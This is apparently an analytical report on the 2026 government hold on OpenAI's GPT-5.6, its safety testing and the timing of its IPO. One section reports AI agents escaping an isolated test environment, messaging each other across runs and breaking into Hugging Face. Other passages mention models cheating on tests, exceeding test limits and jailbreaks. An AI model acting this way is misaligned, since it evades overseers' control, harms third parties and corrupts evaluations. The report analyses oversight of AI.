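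The hold did not cause all of these changes. The four private firms started testing on 3 June, three weeks before the government's request. A launch on 26 June would have given them 23 days before the public got the models, and the preview extended this to as many as 36. OpenAI reports that it fixed everything they found before the general release. UK AISI has not published the dates of its tests, so some of them may also have taken place before the preview.

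Both versions report what share of dangerous hacking exchanges OpenAI's monitoring system caught in a test using deliberately difficult examples, so the results can be compared directly. The overall figure was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. For users' requests alone it rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while for the models' answers it fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. On this measure, the system was about as good after the hold as before it. OpenAI's claim that it was blocking ten times more potentially harmful activity doesn't show whether the system improved during the hold, because it compares Sol with earlier models, not with the version in the preview.

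The hold probably made the release somewhat safer, because it gave OpenAI up to thirteen more days to fix jailbreaks before the public could use them. But the known improvements came from testing that OpenAI had arranged with private firms and the British government. OpenAI could have continued much of that testing without a US government request by choosing to delay the launch, as it later did with Astra.

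### The missing American results

The Commerce Department approved the launch after CAISI's tests, according to The Decoder, so those tests seem to have mattered most to the timing of the release. But CAISI has published no results for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's July report has sections on the findings of Irregular, UK AISI, SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but none on CAISI's. Its April report on GPT-5.5 did include CAISI's tests.

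CAISI does publish some of its work. On 1 May it released NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which assesses a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI may have good reasons to treat an unreleased American model differently, especially if it used classified methods. But UK AISI, also a government body, let OpenAI publish a summary that was unflattering to the company and gave attackers no instructions, and CAISI could presumably do the same.

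Outsiders can't tell what the US government's testing added. If CAISI found a serious weakness and prompted some of the "many changes" that Altman mentioned on 9 July, the hold was clearly worthwhile. If it only confirmed what OpenAI already knew, the public waited mainly so that officials could reassure themselves.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI decided in August to give GPT-5.6-Cyber only to vetted organisations, which suggests that it considered Sol's hacking ability too dangerous for the public once the usual refusals were relaxed. This supports officials' view that the underlying ability needed controls.

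The test results give less support to temporarily holding back the ordinary version. If the safeguards work, the public can use Sol while only vetted customers have access to the riskiest uses, so a short delay adds little protection. If the safeguards fail, anyone with a universal jailbreak can get much of what vetted customers have, and could still do so after the delay. A delay therefore helps only if OpenAI uses the time to strengthen the safeguards.

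### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious incident involving GPT-5.6 was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. The company's AI agents were taking the ExploitGym test in a supposedly isolated environment and escaped to look for the solutions.

In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the break-in together. After a longer investigation, OpenAI attributed the main break-in to the unreleased model, a research prototype it never intended to sell, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running on Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

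The break-in is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI had underrated Sol, but it does show that the tests before release missed what agents could do by working together across runs. Agents in separate test runs found a way to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. Together they could do more than any one of them alone. A rating normally depends on what a model can do in a single run or with helpers that its developer has approved.

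A longer hold on GPT-5.6 would not have prevented the incident. A pre-release review controls when customers get a model, and no customer was involved. The prototype would probably never have gone through a review, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The company had also switched off many of its normal protections to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Officials who tested only the version meant for customers would have seen much less of this behaviour.

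There were warning signs while officials were reviewing GPT-5.6. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this activity was. On 26 June, the day the preview began, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The break-in at Hugging Face started on 10 July, the day after the general release. A test of hacking skill would not have revealed any of this, because it measures what a model can do and does not cover what the developer's other models are doing in its own laboratory.

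A review of behaviour might have done better. METR had reported Sol's cheating on 26 June, and the agents in July were also trying to cheat on a test. The same tendency appeared when UK AISI tested Sol and another company's models in a simulated network from 25 July. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of which involved Sol.

Preventing a break-in like this one would have required reviewers to examine how OpenAI isolated and monitored its models during development. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Outside investigators got close access only after the break-in, when three researchers spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*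 (2026). The September accord, with its internal safety teams and outside auditors, comes closer to this kind of oversight than the review that delayed GPT-5.6 did.

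## The case for listing in 2027 and the case for listing sooner

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's two most senior executives reportedly disagreed about when to go public. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, wanted to wait until 2027. Altman wanted to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. By late June the company was leaning towards Friar's date, mainly because Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion. The draft S-1 OpenAI had submitted earlier that month left both dates open.

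### What a confidential S-1 leads to

After a company submits a draft S-1, SEC staff check whether it tells investors what they need to know and send written comments. The company responds with a revised draft, and the process usually takes several rounds. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good buy. In its June announcement, OpenAI invoked Rule 135, which lets a company give notice of a planned share sale as long as the notice doesn't try to sell the shares. That partly explains why the announcement was only a few sentences long and gave no price or amount.

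The confidential stage has to end at least 15 days before any road show, the series of meetings at which managers present the company to investors and analysts. Under the SEC's 2017 policy, *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, staff review a first registration in private only if the company confirms that it will publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts by then. If there is no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the date on which the company wants its registration to take effect. The SEC kept this condition when it relaxed other parts of the procedure in March 2025, as KPMG notes. It was still applying it in September 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026).

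In the last steps, according to FindLaw, the company revises its prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, to address the SEC's comments. The SEC then declares the registration effective, and at about the same time the company and its banks set the price and the number of shares. So nobody will know for certain until the last day or two whether public investors value OpenAI at $1 trillion.

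The 15-day rule sets a rough deadline for a listing in the first half of 2027. To start trading by 30 June, OpenAI has to publish its S-1 by 8 June if the road show takes one week, or by 1 June if it takes two. Investors will then be able to compare the final version with the draft of June 2026. They won't see the SEC's comment letters until after the IPO, because the SEC publishes them no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

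OpenAI was still near the start of the listing process when the press reported the likely delay. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that the company had set no date and held no pre-IPO meetings with investors. So Altman had not yet tested his $1 trillion target on prospective investors.

### Why wait until 2027

People close to OpenAI were already discussing a 2027 listing in October 2025, eight months before the review of GPT-5.6. In *Why OpenAI Is Likely to Tap Private Investors Again*, Muppidi cited a person involved in the discussions who thought 2027 was the earliest likely date. The IPO would probably be one of the largest in history, and its regulatory review would take a long time. Muppidi expected OpenAI to raise more private money first, which it did in March 2026.

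By spring, the main reason for waiting was that OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and had promised its suppliers much more. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note of 28 April from a financial data firm, put the company's obligations at $1.15 trillion, while IBTimes UK linked Friar's caution to a figure of $600 billion. The two figures probably cover different periods, since PitchBook's sources include an estimate of OpenAI's hardware spending up to 2035. Both far exceed the roughly $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2026.

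Friar and Altman reportedly disagreed about whether OpenAI could pay for its future computing contracts if growth did not pick up again. On 27 April they issued a joint statement calling the reports "ridiculous". PitchBook was more worried by the need for a denial than by the missed revenue targets that led to it, and considered mid- to late 2027 the realistic time to list.

Having to publish results every quarter makes this problem worse for a listed company, because its share price reacts the same day. OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses, according to press reports quoted by Parekh in *AI*. While it is private, it can explain such misses to a few dozen investors. Waiting to list would give its revenue more time to catch up with its commitments before anyone could trade on the gap.

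SpaceX's June IPO gave the advisers a more immediate reason for caution. The company raised $75 billion, but its shares then lost most of their early gains, falling 24% from $202 to $153, according to Quartz's summary of the New York Times report. (Quartz puts the amount raised at over $85 billion, which probably includes the extra shares that banks can sell when demand is strong, usually up to 15% of an offering.) SpaceX was an obvious comparison because it was also worth around $1 trillion and had listed days after OpenAI submitted its draft. But a couple of weeks of trading in one company's shares is weak evidence of what investors would pay for a different company in the autumn.

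OpenAI itself gave a vaguer explanation in its June announcement, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" without naming any. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts*, Altman told staff that month that he expected AI that improves itself to change technology and the world in surprising ways, and that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time".

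He may have meant decisions like the one OpenAI made in August, when it paused some of its work on Astra and held back larger training runs for security reasons. A listed company that did the same would have to explain it to shareholders straight away, and some of them might sue over the lost sales. However, this is an argument for staying private for as long as AI is changing quickly, which could be many years. It isn't a reason to list in the first half of 2027 rather than the autumn of 2026.

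Altman may also have had personal reasons to wait. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, recalled in June that Altman had described himself as "0%" excited about running a public company. Even so, he reportedly preferred to list in 2026.

### Why list sooner

OpenAI's need for cash also supports an early listing. Altman told staff in June that the cost of computing infrastructure could bring the IPO forward. In January, *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (IFR, 2026) cited investment banks as saying that the company faced a $20 billion shortfall that year, as bills came due from Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, which had let it defer payment. Those banks were pitching for work from OpenAI, so they had a reason to make its need for money sound urgent. Two months later OpenAI closed a private round of $122 billion, about six times the shortfall the banks had described.

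It raised that money from more than 25 investors, including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia, and Friar told the Financial Times that investors had wanted more shares than were on offer, according to The Week's *Is ChatGPT's AI crown slipping?* (2026). The round removed the immediate pressure to list, but rivals could still reach public investors first. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all preparing IPOs at valuations of around $1 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* raises the concern that "investor dollars are finite". A pension fund that buys shares in two of these companies has less left to invest in the third.

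Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also argues that a delay would let Anthropic list first and gain the benefits. It quotes Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, who wanted both companies to list so that other software companies could follow. Bankers earn fees from IPOs, so they have a financial reason to want listings sooner.

Listing after Anthropic also has advantages. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, told Axios that OpenAI could watch what Anthropic disclosed and adjust its own documents, while Anthropic drew most of the attention from regulators and the public. This helps OpenAI draft its S-1, but it doesn't make up for the money that investors have already put into a competitor.

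Staff and early investors also have reason to want a listing, because they can't easily sell shares in a private company. OpenAI reduced this pressure by arranging share sales. Axios reported that OpenAI was working on a tender offer, in which buyers offer to purchase shares from existing holders at a set price. Developments Today reported a price of $687.69 a share for an employee sale. Such sales let people cash in part of their holdings at times the company chooses, but they do much less for an investor as large as SoftBank.

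An early listing would also have forced OpenAI to publish audited accounts in a public S-1. By December its private investors were complaining that they couldn't see its finances clearly enough. They would have found answers to many of their questions in the filing, though those answers might not have favoured OpenAI.

### The choice the advisers offered

In June, the advisers gave OpenAI the options of listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion or listing sooner at a lower one. The Decoder reports that the Times learned this from three people involved in the discussions. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had originally aimed to list in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had already hired bankers and lawyers.

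Quartz compares the $1 trillion with the $730 billion valuation, which leaves out the money raised in March. A listed company's market value includes its cash, so the $852 billion figure is the better comparison. Altman was holding out for $148 billion, or 17%, more than that.

A lower valuation would have a limited effect on raising money. When a company sells new shares, the fraction of the company it sells is the amount raised divided by its valuation after the sale. Suppose OpenAI wanted to raise $60 billion. It would sell 6% of the company at a valuation of $1 trillion, or about 7% at $852 billion. Listing sooner at the lower valuation would leave existing shareholders with about one percentage point less of OpenAI, but the company would get the money months earlier.

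The price matters more to people who already own shares. Investors who bought in March at an $852 billion valuation would have made nothing from a listing at that level and lost money on a lower one. Employees tend to compare the value of their shares with the last price they heard, and a flat or falling price makes it harder to recruit with shares instead of cash. A weak debut would also have invited comparisons with SpaceX. These are sensible reasons to avoid a low price, but they don't make $1 trillion a natural minimum. The options also assumed that the market would value OpenAI at $1 trillion in 2027, which no adviser could promise.

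### How long private money could last

Whether OpenAI could afford to wait depends on how quickly it uses cash. The most detailed estimates come from reports published on 1 December, which Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) summarizes. According to The Information, OpenAI could use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

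If those forecasts are right, OpenAI will use $85 billion over the two years, well below the $122 billion it raised in March. It could then reach the end of 2027 without an IPO or raising more private money, which supports Friar's view that the company had time.

But the 2027 estimate depends on revenue tripling. Revenue of $105 billion and cash use of $40 billion imply spending of roughly $145 billion. If OpenAI spent that much and revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, it would use $75 billion in 2027 and $120 billion over the two years, almost all of the $122 billion it raised in March. This rough calculation ignores cash that OpenAI already had and anything it could borrow or cut. But it also ignores that the $122 billion was committed capital, some of which investors may pay in later. Even so, it shows why a company with so much money would go back to investors within months. Kitson reported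 in November that OpenAI wanted a new private round partly in case its 2027 listing was delayed.

### From Friar's August remarks to the smaller private round

Friar played down the IPO as just "another fundraise" when she gave staff the 2027 date on 19 August, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She said the $122 billion gave the company flexibility on timing and that staff shouldn't worry if Anthropic listed first. Staff had some reason to worry, because OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, reported at $6.7 billion, was below Anthropic's for the first time, and its losses had widened sharply.

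The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported that by September Altman had ruled out an IPO in 2026 and OpenAI was in early talks to raise more private money. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

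OpenAI then had to correct its figure for annualised revenue, which is what a company would bring in over a full year at the rate of a recent month or quarter. It told investors in September that the figure would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them in August, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

The lower figure fits the other evidence much better than the August figure. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, so $50 billion in September implies a little over $29 billion at the end of June. Four times the second-quarter revenue is about $27 billion, as expected if sales were growing during that quarter. OpenAI's growth was therefore real and very fast, but investors who had relied on the higher number had good reason to want audited accounts.

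At the end of October, OpenAI cut the size of the round to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion including the new money. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) credits the news to the Financial Times, with confirmation from CNBC on Saturday 31 October. Some investors had reduced their planned investments, and shares in AI companies had just fallen sharply. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round.

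| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion, committed | $852 billion |
| June | IPO, amount not public | $1 trillion, Altman's minimum |
| September | $30 billion privately | At least $1.4 trillion |
| End of October | At most $20 billion privately | $1.25 trillion |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more upbeat on 4 November. He said that the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027 and that business customers now brought in most of its revenue. Kitson names Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as a major reason for the growth in business revenue. That growth helps the case for listing because OpenAI had been losing business customers to Anthropic in the spring. OpenAI hoped to finish the private round before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but didn't.

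### Where the December figures come from

Nearly all the early December reports go back to one Financial Times article of 1 December, which was based on six people familiar with the fundraising. Radar Digital and *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) both credit the Financial Times, while EconoTimes names no source for its figures. The agreement between these outlets is therefore not independent confirmation.

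They also presented some month-old information as news, including the cut to $20 billion. The newer information was that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, had made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, and expected to list in the first half of 2027. The loss includes the cost of paying staff in shares, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates of cash use.

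The round apparently made little progress in November. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by the start of the month, and the Financial Times still gave that figure on 1 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, a financial adviser told the newspaper that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

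EconoTimes describes the first half of 2027 as a delay from 2026. That is true of the plans from early in the year, but Altman had given up on 2026 by September. In August, Friar had mentioned only 2027 as a whole, so the new date is at the early end of her range. It is also sooner than the mid- to late 2027 that PitchBook considered realistic in April.

The private round could make that date harder to keep. In June, a listing at $1 trillion would have given the March investors a 17% gain, but investors who put in money at $1.25 trillion would lose 20% at that valuation. To avoid disappointing them, OpenAI now needs a considerably higher valuation than Altman's old minimum, and it has to get it in a weaker market. If it can't, it will face the choice its advisers described in June, with less cash.

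## Whether government review changed the listing plans

The review of GPT-5.6 probably had little or no effect on OpenAI's move towards a 2027 listing. People inside the company favoured 2027 long before the White House asked OpenAI to hold the models back, and the plan didn't change when the hold ended. Review could still complicate the listing, because OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, will have to tell investors about a process whose rules the government keeps secret.

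### Which came first

Friar had favoured a 2027 listing since at least 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. By early June, Altman had told staff in a message that the faster self-improving AI looked likely to progress, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO". Asianet Newsable quoted the message around 10 June, and the request over GPT-5.6 became known two weeks later.

The idea of waiting did not come from the review, but the review may still have made OpenAI more inclined to wait. On 8 June, Altman still thought OpenAI might list at any time in the next year. By 25 June, the company was leaning towards 2027. Between those dates, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Any of these events could have changed Altman's mind.

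Press coverage points to SpaceX as a reason for OpenAI's wait to list. SiliconANGLE covered both OpenAI stories in one article, but it attributed the wait to the market, especially fear of weak demand from ordinary investors, and to Friar's concerns. Neither that article nor Quartz's summary of the Times report gives the review as a reason.

OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, because a company preparing an IPO has to be careful about what it says in public, and few such companies would want to blame the White House. But the Times relied on unnamed sources, who could have mentioned the review at little risk.

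Events after the hold are more informative. If the review had been an important reason for waiting, an earlier listing should have become more attractive on 9 July, when GPT-5.6 went on general release. Instead, Friar told staff in August to expect a listing by 2027, and Altman had ruled out 2026 by September. The threat of another hold could still have been a reason to wait, but Anthropic faced the same threat and listed in November.

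Rapid progress in AI gave Altman a reason to keep OpenAI private and gave officials a reason to worry about GPT-5.6. The government review and the timing of the listing may therefore share a cause, which is more plausible than one having caused the other.

The listing may also have influenced how OpenAI handled the review. The company had submitted its draft S-1 sixteen days before Altman told staff about the request, and it would have had to describe any serious dispute with the government in the final version. According to Asianet Newsable, it was also in talks to lease a 10-gigawatt data centre campus on federal land in Ohio. Both gave OpenAI good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government and accept a short preview. This is a guess about motives, but it is more plausible than the idea that a two-week hold in the summer delayed the IPO from the autumn to the next year.

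### Why SoftBank's shares fell

According to Dina, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% after the reports, their sharpest one-day drop in months. SiliconANGLE wrote that "the news" had also lowered the shares of Kioxia, which makes memory chips for AI servers. Because that article covers both the preview and the IPO, readers could easily conclude that investors were reacting to the government's request.

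The claim is harder to interpret because the article is timestamped 18:48 on 25 June in New York, which was 7:48 the next morning in Tokyo, more than an hour before the stock exchange there opened. SiliconANGLE may have added the sentence later, or meant trading outside Japan.

The pattern of losses suggests that investors cared mostly about the IPO. Dina reports that SoftBank's investors had bet on a listing soon, and SoftBank can't easily sell its OpenAI shares before then. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped. Banks earn large fees from an IPO but lose very little if an AI model comes out two weeks late. Kioxia's fall is more ambiguous, because a later IPO could leave OpenAI with less money for servers, but limits on selling AI models could also reduce demand for chips.

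One day's prices can't properly separate the two effects, because both stories appeared within hours of each other in an already nervous market. A better test would be SoftBank's share price around 8 July, when investors learned that the hold was ending but had heard nothing new about the IPO. If the review had caused much of the fall, the shares should have partly recovered then.

### What a hold costs in sales

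Under pre-release review, a major product's launch date depends partly on officials, and so do revenue forecasts that assume a particular date.

To get a sense of the size of the effect, suppose a company has revenue of $40 billion a year, spread evenly over 365 days. It takes in about $110 million a day, or $1.42 billion in 13 days. A hold on a new model doesn't put all of that at risk, because customers go on paying for the old one. The company loses only the extra sales that the new model would have brought:

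lost sales = annual revenue × (days held ÷ 365) × uplift

The uplift is the percentage by which the new model would raise the company's total sales.

| Length of hold | Uplift of 5% | Uplift of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | $71 million (0.2% of annual revenue) | $285 million (0.7%) |
| 43 days | $236 million (0.6%) | $942 million (2.4%) |

The second row assumes a full 30-day review followed by a 13-day preview, with no overlap with the company's own testing.

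These figures are probably too high for most launches. Sales rarely rise by the full uplift on the first day, and some customers will buy two weeks later instead. A new model can also reduce revenue from some customers. Anyone who switched from GPT-5.5 to the cheaper Terra and used it no more than before would have paid OpenAI less.

The effect on profit is smaller still, because AI companies usually subsidise their most powerful models at first, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out. Anthropic had planned to include its new models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra for them, so the export control cut short a period when the company was subsidising its most expensive models ever.

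The formula leaves out one serious cost, the revenue lost when customers switch to a competitor during the hold and don't come back. If a hold drove away customers worth 1% of revenue for a year, the company would lose $400 million, more than either figure for a 13-day hold.

A short hold can also move sales from one quarter to the next. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the second quarter would have included five days of the extra sales. With a 20% uplift, those sales would be worth $110 million, or about 1% of a $10 billion quarter. A listed company that had promised analysts a particular figure could miss it by that much because of a government decision, and its shares might fall by much more than 1%.

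Even if SoftBank had borne the whole $285 million, the loss would have been less than half a percent of the roughly $65 billion it expected to have in OpenAI by October. Thirteen days of lost sales therefore can't explain SoftBank's 13% fall, although fear of much longer holds in future might explain part of it.

### What companies have to tell investors

An S-1 must include risk factors. Under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, these cover the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

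In a case about Facebook, a federal appeals court decided in 2023 that investors could sue over a risk factor that presented a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened. OpenAI therefore can't safely write that officials "may" ask it to hold back a model without adding that they did so in June 2026.

Item 303 of the same rules requires management to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. Based on the figures in the table, a single 13-day hold probably wouldn't qualify. Regular holds of unknown length could, because they would affect every major launch. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Another export control could therefore be material even if it is unlikely.

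A company planning an IPO may not promote its shares to the general public until it has published its S-1, and then only within limits. Anthropic therefore announced its confidential filing of 1 June in a few sentences, under Rule 135, which OpenAI also used a week later. Anthropic said that the price and number of shares had not been set and that the IPO would depend on market conditions. Companies may still publish ordinary product news for customers, so OpenAI could announce the GPT-5.6 preview. It would have taken a much bigger legal risk by publicly telling future shareholders how much the model would add to revenue.

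After the IPO, Regulation FD will require OpenAI to make public any material information it gives to analysts or to shareholders who might trade on it. Altman told staff about the hold on a Wednesday in June, and the public learned of it from a leak on Thursday. If OpenAI had already been listed and the news was material, employees could not legally have traded its shares before the leak, and the company's lawyers would probably have wanted a public announcement before the staff meeting.

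### The problem with a secret review

Regulation FD doesn't stop a company from talking to officials, or to customers in the normal course of business. So in a review like the one in June, officials, testers and about 20 partners would know before shareholders whether a major launch was on schedule. Insider trading law forbids them to profit from that knowledge, and the STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that the ban covers federal employees. The ban deters misuse of the information, but other shareholders still don't have it.

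A company listed in the United States can often keep important facts private between its regular reports, as long as its silence doesn't make something it has said misleading. This becomes difficult if the company has told investors to expect a model in June and officials privately ask it to wait. Investors will go on relying on the old date if it says nothing, but explaining the delay may reveal that the model passed the threshold in a classified hacking test.

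SEC Rule 171 under the Securities Act resolves part of this conflict by keeping classified information out of prospectuses. A company couldn't publish a classified test result there even if shareholders wanted to see it. It could still announce that a launch was late without giving the reason. Investors would then have to guess whether the model was dangerous, the officials were slow or the product wasn't finished, and each would affect the share price differently.

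Without a copy of the August framework, lawyers who want to describe it in a risk factor have to rely on notes and memory, and investors can't check the description. Disclosure is easier for drug companies, even though their regulator is stricter. The Food and Drug Administration gives them a target date for its decision on a new drug, and they routinely announce that date to investors.

The SEC has handled a similar conflict before. Its 2023 rule on disclosing hacking incidents allowed companies to delay a disclosure if the Attorney General found that it would endanger national security or public safety. A comparable rule for pre-release review would at least establish who decides what can be withheld from investors, and for how long.

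### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to disclose government intervention that was far more disruptive than OpenAI's preview. It lost its two best models to the export control on 12 June, eleven days after confidentially filing for an IPO, though its less powerful models stayed on sale. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted in another Fortune (2026) article, thought investors should have expected government intervention.

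Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published its directive, but Anthropic described it publicly, first in its June statement and then in its prospectus. Reuters saw the prospectus before it was public, and Business Standard published the Reuters report on 2 October as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the government could take similar action again, and that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how they ended.

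Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Its warnings to investors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the passage on export controls. In it, Anthropic warns that future restrictions could last longer than those of June or cover more models, and that it may need authorisation before people of certain nationalities can use its technology or source code, even inside the United States. The company also admits that its compliance measures have not always worked and that it has reported its own violations.

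*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing separately cites the White House's framework for reviewing models before release. Anthropic also warns that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, or enforcement that similar rivals might not face. The filing doesn't name Trump. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had raised much the same concern in June.

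Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because a warning helps them if shareholders later sue, so a warning doesn't mean that the company thinks the event is likely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. The passage on export controls deserves more attention than most because it concerns something that had already happened.

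Investors would most like to know how long future reviews take and what a company has to show to pass. These accounts of the filing cover neither, perhaps because the framework is secret.

The threat of new controls didn't prevent Anthropic from listing. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share, 160 days after the export control took effect. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 80% more than the $965 billion of the earlier funding round. The price might have been higher without the threat.

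### How OpenAI's position differs

Anthropic lost more to government intervention than OpenAI did and still listed first. This is good evidence that review alone did not stop OpenAI from listing, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have listed just as easily, because Anthropic was in better financial shape. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, while OpenAI was on course to use up about $45 billion over the year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June, largely because it had focused early on business customers.

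Anthropic was also closer to the $1 trillion valuation Altman wanted for OpenAI. That was 17% above OpenAI's valuation in its last funding round but less than 4% above Anthropic's.

The timing of the export control helped too. Anthropic restored its models on 1 July, almost four months before it published its S-1, so investors could see how the episode had ended. If the export control had come during the road show, Anthropic would have had to revise its prospectus while investors were deciding whether to buy, and it might have had to postpone the IPO.

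OpenAI may find it difficult to avoid that situation. Anthropic took 24 days from publishing its S-1 to its first day of trading, and OpenAI has been releasing a major model about every 70 days. If OpenAI also needs 24 days, faces a 13-day hold on each new model, and picks its IPO date without regard to its releases, the chance that a hold overlaps with those 24 days is (24 + 13) ÷ 70, or about 53%. If review and preview together take 43 days, the chance rises to about 96%. OpenAI could plan its releases around the IPO, but to do that reliably it would need to know in advance how long officials will take.
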